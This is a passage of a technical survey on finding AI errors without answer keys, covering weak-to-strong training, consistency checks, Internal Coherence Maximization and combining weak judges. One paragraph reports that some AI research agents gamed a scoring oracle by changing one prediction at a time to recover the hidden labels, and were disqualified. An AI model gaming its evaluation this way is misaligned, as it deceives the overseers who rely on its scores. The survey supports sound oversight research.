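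The reward model did transfer across domains, but in the opposite direction, from human preferences to mathematics, where using it as the reward worked nearly as well as checking the answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something about correctness. But training on chat prompts produced the same gains, and 1,000 of them were enough for most of the improvement on MATH500, so the model being trained may have needed only a little training of almost any kind to use skills it already had. Measuring how accurately the reward model distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones would help to settle this.

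The chat scores also reflect another model's preferences, and an answer can be preferred and still contain errors. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the chat-trained model first too, but by a smaller margin.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu (2025) tried instead to make open-ended tasks checkable, in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. They took pairs of responses in which one was marked as preferred, shuffled each pair, and trained a model to pick the preferred one. A simple rule can mark the choice exactly, though the preferences it checks against are still a proxy label. With a small amount of reward-model training mixed in, this method beat reward-model training alone by 2.6 points for one model and 3.3 for another, averaged over seven open-ended benchmarks.

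### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In the uncheckable domain, the only labels available may come from people or models that are worse at the task than the model in training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this. They trained small models on true labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those labels, mistakes included. The larger models consistently did better than the small ones.

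Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the same strong model trained on true labels. If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

A student can outperform its teacher because its earlier training already covered some of what the task requires. If the teacher's mistakes have no pattern the student can detect, the true pattern may be the easiest one to learn. But the student can also learn a detectable pattern in the mistakes, such as approving whatever is fluent.

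The students in Wen and colleagues' study judged which of two chat responses was better, or whether a solution in mathematics or code was correct. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing methods, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

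One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong. It estimates the teacher's rates of misses and false alarms, which can vary with the teacher's confidence and with whether the strong model's own first guess agrees with the teacher. It uses these rates to calculate the probability that each label is correct. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process using the improved student's guesses.

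Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method from the chat task recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer in code. Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They again blame weak first guesses, possibly due to how they asked for them. These methods seem to work by drawing out what the strong model already knows, so they help less where it knows little.

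The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from those labels each time. Some worked out the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. Agents that didn't cheat could still use the scores to decide which ideas to keep. A developer working on research plans would have no such score. Anthropic hopes that a method found on checkable tasks will be general enough to use on "fuzzier" ones, such as judging how well a model scopes a research project.

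Some methods discard doubtful labels instead of correcting them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives each weak label a trust score and uses the scores to filter the training data. In world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, student models trained this way matched, and sometimes beat, those trained on true labels. The comparison was possible because all three domains have answer keys.

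### Using the weak model as a critic

A weak model that can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to point out a missing condition or a case worth checking. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong one revised it. On two years of a mathematics competition, a critic that solved only 40% of the problems itself raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

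With a larger model and a different critic, single-attempt accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gains were larger when a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, but choosing the right attempt would require an answer key.

| Share solved in 16 attempts | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 83.8% | 77.8% |
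| With the weak critic | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| With a critique chosen for being harmful | 83.3% | 88.0% |

For the bottom row, Jin and colleagues looked for a critique that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and reused it on every attempt. This wiped out the benefit in science, but most of the benefit remained in following instructions, which suggests that much of it came from having a second try. The experiment can't separate the effect of the critique from that of a second try because it had no condition in which the strong model revised its answer without a critique.

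Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as though it had received a helpful critique. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. Accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The gain in following instructions, from 61.6% to about 68.7%, held up better. Checking that the revised answer is correct requires an answer key. Without one, the developer would face the same error-detection problem in telling good critiques from misleading ones.

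### Testing transfer without the target's answers

Showing that a detector works on uncheckable tasks would require labels for those tasks, which the developer doesn't have. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests.

The most common test is to treat a checkable domain as if it were uncheckable. A developer might train a judge on mathematics, apply it to code without using any code labels, and use the code's test results only at the end, to score the judge. Wen and colleagues similarly applied training methods developed on chat to mathematics and code, although they allowed some tuning of settings in the new domains. The test is informative only if the true labels play no part in choosing the judge or its settings. A developer who tries 50 judges and reports the one that did best on code has used the code labels to choose the judge.

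A good result on code may not extend to essays, because mistakes in code, like those in mathematics, usually have a definite location and consequence. It helps to hold out several domains, including one as unlike the training data as possible, and to look at the worst result as well as the average. The second of Anthropic's two methods would have looked dependable if the researchers had tried it only on mathematics. Solutions with expert-marked flaws, like those in *FindTheFlaws*, give developers more subjects to hold out.

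Developers can also run a small audit in the target domain, since testing takes far fewer labels than training. If experts examine 50 of the detector's flags and confirm 40, its precision is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. To estimate recall, the experts would also have to search a random sample of unflagged work. As with capture-recapture, the estimate would leave out errors that nobody can see.

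## Consistency as a sign of correctness

A consistency check can find errors without any true labels, whereas an expert audit needs at least a few. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to the event not happening. The forecaster should be willing to pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens, and 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so buying both costs 1.10 and returns 1. At least one of the two probabilities must therefore be wrong, and we can know this before the event, without any opinion about how likely it is.

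*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns consistency into a general test for errors. The tester picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, asks the model each question separately, and checks whether its answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong.

The test works even when the model is far better at the task than the tester. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays at a superhuman level and scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, but it changed Leela's score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. A search that evolved positions to produce contradictions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's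 estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

### Measuring inconsistent forecasts

Fluri and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models on questions about the future, most of which nobody could yet answer. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | What must hold | Size of a violation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
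|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Every wording gets the same forecast | Largest gap between two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A running total never falls, and a sprint record never gets slower | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is 1 if the forecasts are in the right order and −1 if the order is reversed | 42.0% | 16.0% |
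| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | Square root of the gap between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' output explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

The negation measure has a weakness. It gives the same score to forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 as to forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums are 0.10 away from 1. But if 0.89 is right, the second forecast should have been 0.11, which is eleven times higher. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead measure the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, under market rules that make errors near 0 and 1 more costly. If the forecaster gives p to A and q to not-A, the guaranteed profit is

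−2 · log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The first measure is zero when p and q add up to 1, about 0.010 when they are 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 when they are 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure. Their second measure is how many standard deviations the real forecasts are from those of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts how often each event occurs.

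They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, then compared the violations with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between its forecasts and what happened. A lower Brier score is better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. These are some of the correlations for the guaranteed-profit measure.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
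|---|---|---|
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same forecast for a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the second measure, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the correlation arises because better models are better at most things. A forecaster's error rate on a general knowledge exam also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The sample of forecasters was also small, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than guessing.

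These correlations compare one forecaster with another, so they could help a developer choose between two systems. But someone building an error detector would need to know whether a given system's inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones, and the correlations don't show that.

### Why passing proves little

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything always passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It passes seven of the ten conditions that Paleka and colleagues list. It fails the three that rule out giving the same number to every question, including the two conditional-probability checks that tracked accuracy best. For example, if A has probability 0.5 and B given A has probability 0.5, then "A and B" should have probability 0.25, but the forecaster also gives it 0.5.

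Harder checks don't remove the problem, because a false story can be perfectly consistent. A forecaster who mistakenly thinks a candidate has dropped out of an election can give probabilities about the vote, the cabinet and next year's budget that all fit together.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions and adjusts its answers to remove contradictions between them. It became more consistent on the checks used for this adjustment, but neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other checks reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar result when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

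Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Violations fell on four of the five reported checks, but the guaranteed profit on the negation check rose by 46%.

A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and of winning by at least 5% at 0.50. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and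 the change makes it less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions, and had GPT-5.1 forecast those too. The test set had 1,587 original questions with known outcomes.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in monotonicity violations |
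|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Language model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |

The method in the second row removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The trained model did best on accuracy, but its improvement shrank to 2.7% when it saw only the numbers and not the reasoning behind each forecast. It had also trained on earlier questions with known outcomes, so this approach still needs an answer key. A contradiction shows where to look for an error, but deciding which forecast to change takes other information.

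### Checks on questions that no event will settle

Unlike forecasts, many questions in philosophy or AI strategy will never resolve, so a consistency check may be one of the few automatic tests available for them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes ACCoRD, a benchmark that applies such checks to questions people have to answer mainly by argument. Separate copies of a model assign probabilities or rank options, and the benchmark tests whether their answers are consistent. For example, the model contradicts itself if one copy gives "A and B" a higher probability than another copy gives A.

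Language models wrote close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, about 4% of the total. Only those count towards the index, which combines ACCoRD with two other benchmarks. Hand checking matters because a bad constraint makes a consistent model look inconsistent. For instance, if "not A" leaves open a case that A also leaves open, the two probabilities needn't add up to 1. Such errors are easier to rule out for forecasts, which come with written rules for how they resolve. Yuan and colleagues found no mistakes when they inspected 150 of their automatically approved groups of questions.

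A score of 100 on ACCoRD means perfect consistency and 0 corresponds to random guessing. As of August 2026, the best models were still well below 100. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default. But for the reasons above, a high score would be weak evidence that the model's views are right.

A developer can turn consistency violations into training labels, but the labels are incomplete. Two claims that contradict each other get the label "at least one of these is wrong", and the detector has to learn from other examples which is more likely to be wrong. The label is more informative when a question has exactly one right answer, because if a model gives five different answers, at least four are wrong.

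### Errors that a model repeats

A common kind of error detector samples a model's answer to the same question several times, with some randomness, and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of error. A model with no firm basis for a date or a name will often produce a different one each time.

But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these self-consistent errors and tests detectors on them separately. Detectors based on consistency had an AUROC of 0.5 or below. We'd expect 0.5 if repeated wrong answers looked just like repeated right ones. The AUROC can be lower because the test includes only errors where the model's samples agree, but also includes some correct answers where they disagree. The detector scores those correct answers as more suspect than the errors.

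An overall AUROC can hide this failure. Suppose a detector scores 0.95 on errors that vary between samples and 0.50 on errors that don't. If 60% of the errors vary, its overall AUROC is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50, or 0.77, which looks useful. If only 20% vary, it is 0.59. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary but about as many self-consistent errors, or more. So this kind of detector should become less useful as models improve, even if the detector itself doesn't change. Tan and colleagues suggest using a second model as well, since different models often make different self-consistent errors.

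### Internal Coherence Maximization

Besides serving as a test, consistency can produce labels for training a judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which starts with a pretrained language model and a set of unlabeled items, such as solutions to mathematics problems. ICM searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels that is most coherent according to the model, then trains the model on those labels.

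ICM gives every possible set of labels D a score,

U(D) = α · Σ log P(label i | item i, all the other labeled items) − (number of contradictions).

The first part is mutual predictability. To calculate it, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other items with their labels, and takes the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every item and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognizes, such as "true" for valid solutions and "false" for flawed ones.

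The second part is needed because labeling every item "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts points for contradictions, using only simple rules. Two different final answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A.

Trying every possible set of labels is out of the question, since 1,000 items have 2 to the power of 1,000 of them. ICM builds up a good set step by step:

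1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. It picks another item, or one that already has a label, and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. It repairs any contradictions.
4. It compares the new score with the old one. If the score has gone up, it keeps the change. If the score has gone down by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

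The fourth step lets the search escape a poor early pattern. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 10, and less than a 1% chance when T is 1.

The repair in step 3 works on one contradictory pair at a time. If two solutions with different answers are both labeled "true", ICM compares the three alternatives (only the first is true, only the second is true, or neither is) and picks the one with the highest score. It does this before deciding whether to keep the new label, because otherwise a correct new label could be rejected just for contradicting wrong labels already in the set.

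Wen and colleagues found that without this repair, the penalty in the score wasn't enough to prevent contradictions. This is probably because they usually start with α at 50. At that value, a fall in one label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the score by about 20 points, while a contradictory pair lowers it by only two.

### How well the labels worked

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels and on two alternatives.

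| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which chat response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are the true ones, except in the chat task, where each came from a single human annotator. The test for that task used the majority view of four people. Models do much better than people on the blog task, where five annotators labeled the posts with perfect consistency but were right only 60% of the time.

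Anthropic also tried a version of ICM on Claude Sonnet 4. It used the ICM labels for 5,000 pairs of responses to train a reward model, then used that reward model to train a chat assistant. For comparison, it trained a second assistant with a reward model based on production-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure preference rather than correctness.

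These are strong results for a method that uses no labels. Wen and colleagues think ICM only brings out concepts the pretrained model already has, such as mathematical correctness. They tested the limits of this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

Removing the contradiction rules made results only moderately worse on the misconceptions task. The rules were essential on the chat task, because without them the search nearly always ended up giving everything the same label.

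In another experiment, Wen and colleagues flipped some correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels did substantially worse than models given ICM's, probably because ICM's labels fit better with how the model already represents the task. This fit improves average accuracy, but it also suggests that ICM's mistakes fit that representation too, and a judge trained on them is unlikely to catch the same mistakes in that model's own work.

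### When coherence recovers the truth

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why methods like this work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability that the model would give all of them together:

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | question n, answers 1 to n − 1).

This differs slightly from ICM's score, which is based on predicting each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Coherence (χ) is never above zero, and −χ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model, so a coherent set of answers is one the model can compress well.

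Statistical learning theory has long favoured short descriptions, because a simple rule that fits many examples is less likely to have done so by luck. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this for coherence. Suppose we know the true answers to N randomly chosen questions. Then, with probability 1 − δ, a set of answers has an accuracy on all the questions that differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

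√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

If the answers take 100 bits to describe and δ is 5%, the gap is at most 32 percentage points with 1,000 known answers and 10 points with 10,000. They also show that a guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available.

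The guarantee requires N known answers, though, and without any, the formula gives no bound. The case for maximizing coherence alone rests on the conjecture that, because a pretrained model has already learned from many true statements, answers that cohere with the model also cohere with those statements. Qiu and colleagues support this with a heuristic argument but say they haven't proved it.

One of their examples shows how maximizing coherence can fail even when the model's probabilities are correct. People choose a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. There is a 30% chance that someone uses mayonnaise for both, and a 17.5% chance of each of four other combinations, including mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers. But a person has a 35% chance of using mustard on a burger and the same chance of using ketchup on fries,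 so guessing mustard and ketchup gets more individual answers right on average. Maximizing coherence finds the most likely combination of answers, but each answer in it may be less likely than some alternative.

If the theory is right, coherence should help most where the training text was mostly accurate. If a mistake is common in that text, the false answer may cohere best with everything else the model has learned. Coherence would therefore be a poor guide in a research field where most papers share an unproven assumption.

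The experiments in the same paper are small, and Qiu and colleagues call them preliminary. In the one most relevant to error detection, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and also deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters scored the deceptive solutions higher when it judged each solution separately. When the researchers instead measured how much better the judge could predict each solution after seeing solutions to related problems, the honest ones scored higher. This is encouraging because the judge was much too weak to follow the mathematics. But GPT-5 made these errors on purpose, and an honest mistake that runs through all of a model's work might look just as coherent as the truth.

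In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the true answers. In earlier trials the model sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the model's original state.

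### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning can use agreement more directly. Under a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. A self-certainty reward needs no vote. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the response, so more confident responses get higher rewards.

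Neither reward depends on the truth. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 100 problems, each with one tempting wrong answer. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its accuracy is 54%. Majority-vote training makes the more common answer to each problem more common still. If this continues until the model always gives the same answer to each problem, it will be right on the 70 and wrong on the 30, and its accuracy will rise to 70%. If the right answer is instead more common on only 30 of the problems, the same training lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%.

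Even when this training succeeds, it makes errors harder to detect. Before training, the model's answers varied, and the variation gave some warning that they might be wrong. After training, it answers all 100 problems with complete consistency, and 30 of its answers are self-consistent errors, which a developer can no longer find by looking for disagreement among the model's answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found much the same across a range of rewards that come from the model itself. In their analysis, all of these rewards "sharpen" the model's initial preferences, which helps if the model tends to be confident when it is right and does serious harm if it doesn't. In their experiments, performance first rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended on the starting model rather than on engineering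 choices. Performance can fall further than in the example above, since a model that gives the same answer to every question would earn the full majority-vote reward.

Some evidence points the other way. He et al. report that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong, and that incorrect majority votes could still improve its reasoning. An incorrect vote can still provide some correct feedback. For example, if four of ten answers agree on the same wrong number, two are right and four are scattered wrong guesses, the vote rewards the wrong number and penalizes the two right answers, but it also penalizes the four scattered guesses. The training may also strengthen general habits, such as working carefully through each step, that help on other problems.

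So a wrong vote can be useful for training a model that solves problems, but it is much less useful for training an error detector. The detector is trained on a wrong answer labeled "right" and a right answer labeled "wrong", and accurate labels on the scattered guesses don't correct either label. He et al. consider rewards from outside the model more promising for large-scale training. Their example kept improving in early tests without the collapse, but it relies on tasks where a solution is easier to check than to find, and that condition is hard to meet in domains without an answer key.

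### Three conditions that mislead these methods

Most tests of label-free methods use tidy datasets. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built less tidy ones. They tested a method similar to ICM, though not ICM itself, that repeatedly labels the data using the model's own previous labels as examples. Earlier work had found this method to be about as accurate as ICM while using much less compute. They also tested several probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Some use no labels and look for a direction in that activity that separates a statement from its opposite. Another was trained on easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

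A dataset may contain a feature that stands out more to the model than truth does. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation had less effect, and changing the tense had almost none. When the researchers asked for the factual correctness of a set of political statements, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

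Real data is also often unbalanced, because errors tend to be rare. In one test, the task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the probe trained on easy statements, which doesn't use those examples. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, however, some label-free probes did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong than with a balanced mix, though they did worse when all were right.

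The third problem is that some questions have no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements and looked for methods that were confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. Some methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all were about as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics. A detector with this fault would confidently judge parts of an essay that can't be judged right or wrong.

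The researchers tried two remedies. The first combined the label-free objective with training on easy labeled examples, which they hoped would steer the probe towards truth. The second combined many label-free probes, in the hope that at least some had found truth instead of politics or flattery. Certain combinations of probes were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more closely than political leaning. But neither remedy was reliable. With the larger model, on the command data with few or no malicious examples, both did worse than the probe trained on easy statements alone. Neither fixed the overconfidence about value judgements.

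Some of these datasets are artificial, and fine-tuning methods like ICM might cope better than probes. But the label-free probes had help that they wouldn't get in practice. Such a probe separates the data into two groups without showing which group is "true", and Canavan and colleagues used the answers to choose whichever reading gave the higher AUROC. Having the answers also let them see the methods fail. A developer with no true labels might unknowingly train a detector of political leaning, find that its verdicts were confident and consistent, and use it to detect errors.

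## Combining judges that are each unreliable

A second model can catch errors that the first one always repeats, as long as it doesn't make the same errors. With three or more judges, a developer can estimate how accurate each one is from how often they agree, without any true labels. Weak supervision uses this idea to combine the judges' noisy votes on each piece of work into one better label. The developer can then train a detector on the combined labels.

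The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method works by repeated guessing:

1. It uses the votes on each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. It compares each judge with that guess to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.
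3. It recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges with lower estimated error rates.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Data programming, which Alexander Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the human judges with short programs. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* that these programs often encode rules of thumb, may abstain on much of the data, and needn't always be right. For example, one program might flag any essay that cites a nonexistent source and abstain on the rest. A statistical model then combines the programs' votes into a single probabilistic label for each example.

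### Three judges and no answers

With three judges, we can do the calculation by hand. Each judge votes +1 if a piece of work seems wrong and −1 if it seems right. We assume half of the work is wrong and each judge is equally accurate on wrong and right work. The crucial assumption is conditional independence, which means that, among pieces of work that are all wrong or all right, whether one judge errs doesn't change the probability that another does.

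Let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a judge who guesses has a = 0 and a perfect judge has a = 1. The product of two judges' votes, s₁s₂, is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the product doesn't depend on what the truth is, only on whether each judge got it right. Because their mistakes are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

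E[s₁s₂] = a₁a₂.

Suppose that the averages for the three pairs are 0.48 for judges 1 and 2, 0.32 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.24 for judges 2 and 3. (These correspond to agreeing on 74%, 66% and 62% of the work.) Multiplying the first two averages and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So a₁ is 0.8, and judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. The equations also allow a₁ to be −0.8, with the other two values negative, because three judges who are usually wrong would agree just as often. Anyone using the method therefore has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

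The accuracies turn each pattern of votes into a probability, which can serve as a training label.

| Votes | Probability that the work is wrong |
|---|---|
| All three say "wrong" | 98.8% |
| Only judge 3 says "right" | 93.9% |
| Only judge 2 says "right" | 84.0% |
| Only judge 1 says "right" | 50.9% |

A majority vote would give all four cases the same label and would be right only 90.2% of the time, hardly better than judge 1 alone. The probabilities are more useful for training because they show that the label for the last case is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

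### When two judges share mistakes

Now suppose that judges 1 and 2 learned from similar data and share some mistakes. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they are both wrong on 5% of the work, instead of the 2% we would expect from independent mistakes. They now agree on 80% of the work, and the average of s₁s₂ rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The method treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

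| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent mistakes | Estimate when 1 and 2 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 67.9% |

The method overrates the two related judges and underrates the independent one. When judges 1 and 2 mark the work wrong and judge 3 marks it right, the method puts the probability that the work is wrong at 97.7%, but the true probability is 86.5%. A detector trained on these probabilities would learn to be overconfident when the first two judges share a mistake.

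With three judges, the developer usually can't tell from the votes whether the judges share mistakes, because three accuracies can nearly always explain three agreement rates. Four judges have six agreement rates, so the model may visibly fail to fit if two judges share mistakes. But that check doesn't help if the same thing influences every judge. If they all respond to polish, for example, the model may fit their votes perfectly while measuring how well each judge detects polish rather than truth.

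### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) used this approach to choose among many answers to the same question. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 other open models judged every answer. Some judges were reward models, and others were chat models that gave a yes-or-no verdict.

The system, called Weaver, first converts all the scores to yes-or-no votes and drops judges whose votes are too one-sided to be useful. As in the three-judge example, it then estimates the accuracies that best fit how often each pair of judges agrees, but it uses separate accuracies for right and wrong answers. Finally, it picks the answer with the highest probability of being correct. The table gives the share of questions where each method picked a correct answer, averaged over four benchmarks and on a set of graduate-level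 science questions.

| Method | Average | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer, without judges | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Averaging the ten reward models was worse than using the top-ranked one alone, which scored 72.7%. The judges differed widely in accuracy, so it mattered which ones got the most weight.

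Weaver needs true labels for about 1% of the data, to estimate how many answers are correct and to decide what score counts as a "yes". In one comparison, a fixed cut-off gave an average of 79.0%, against 84.5% with labels for 1% of the data and 87.5% with 5%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used an answer key to leave out reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. A developer working on research plans would have to collect the labels from experts and might not be able to screen the judges at all.

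Screening the judges seems to matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues used Weaver to check room layouts and poster designs. Their judges were small programs, written by GPT-5.4, that checked things like whether the chairs in a room faced the piano. Weaver's own filter for bad judges wasn't enough, and the method failed. The team then tested each program on about ten layouts that a person had labeled, and kept only the programs that did well in certain respects. After that, Weaver generally did better than a majority vote or the single best program.

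Saad-Falcon and colleagues turned the votes into a detector by training a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities from the question and the answer. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance on the science questions and took far less compute to run than 33 judges. The test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, so the result doesn't show how well the small model would do in a new domain.

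### How often models make the same mistakes

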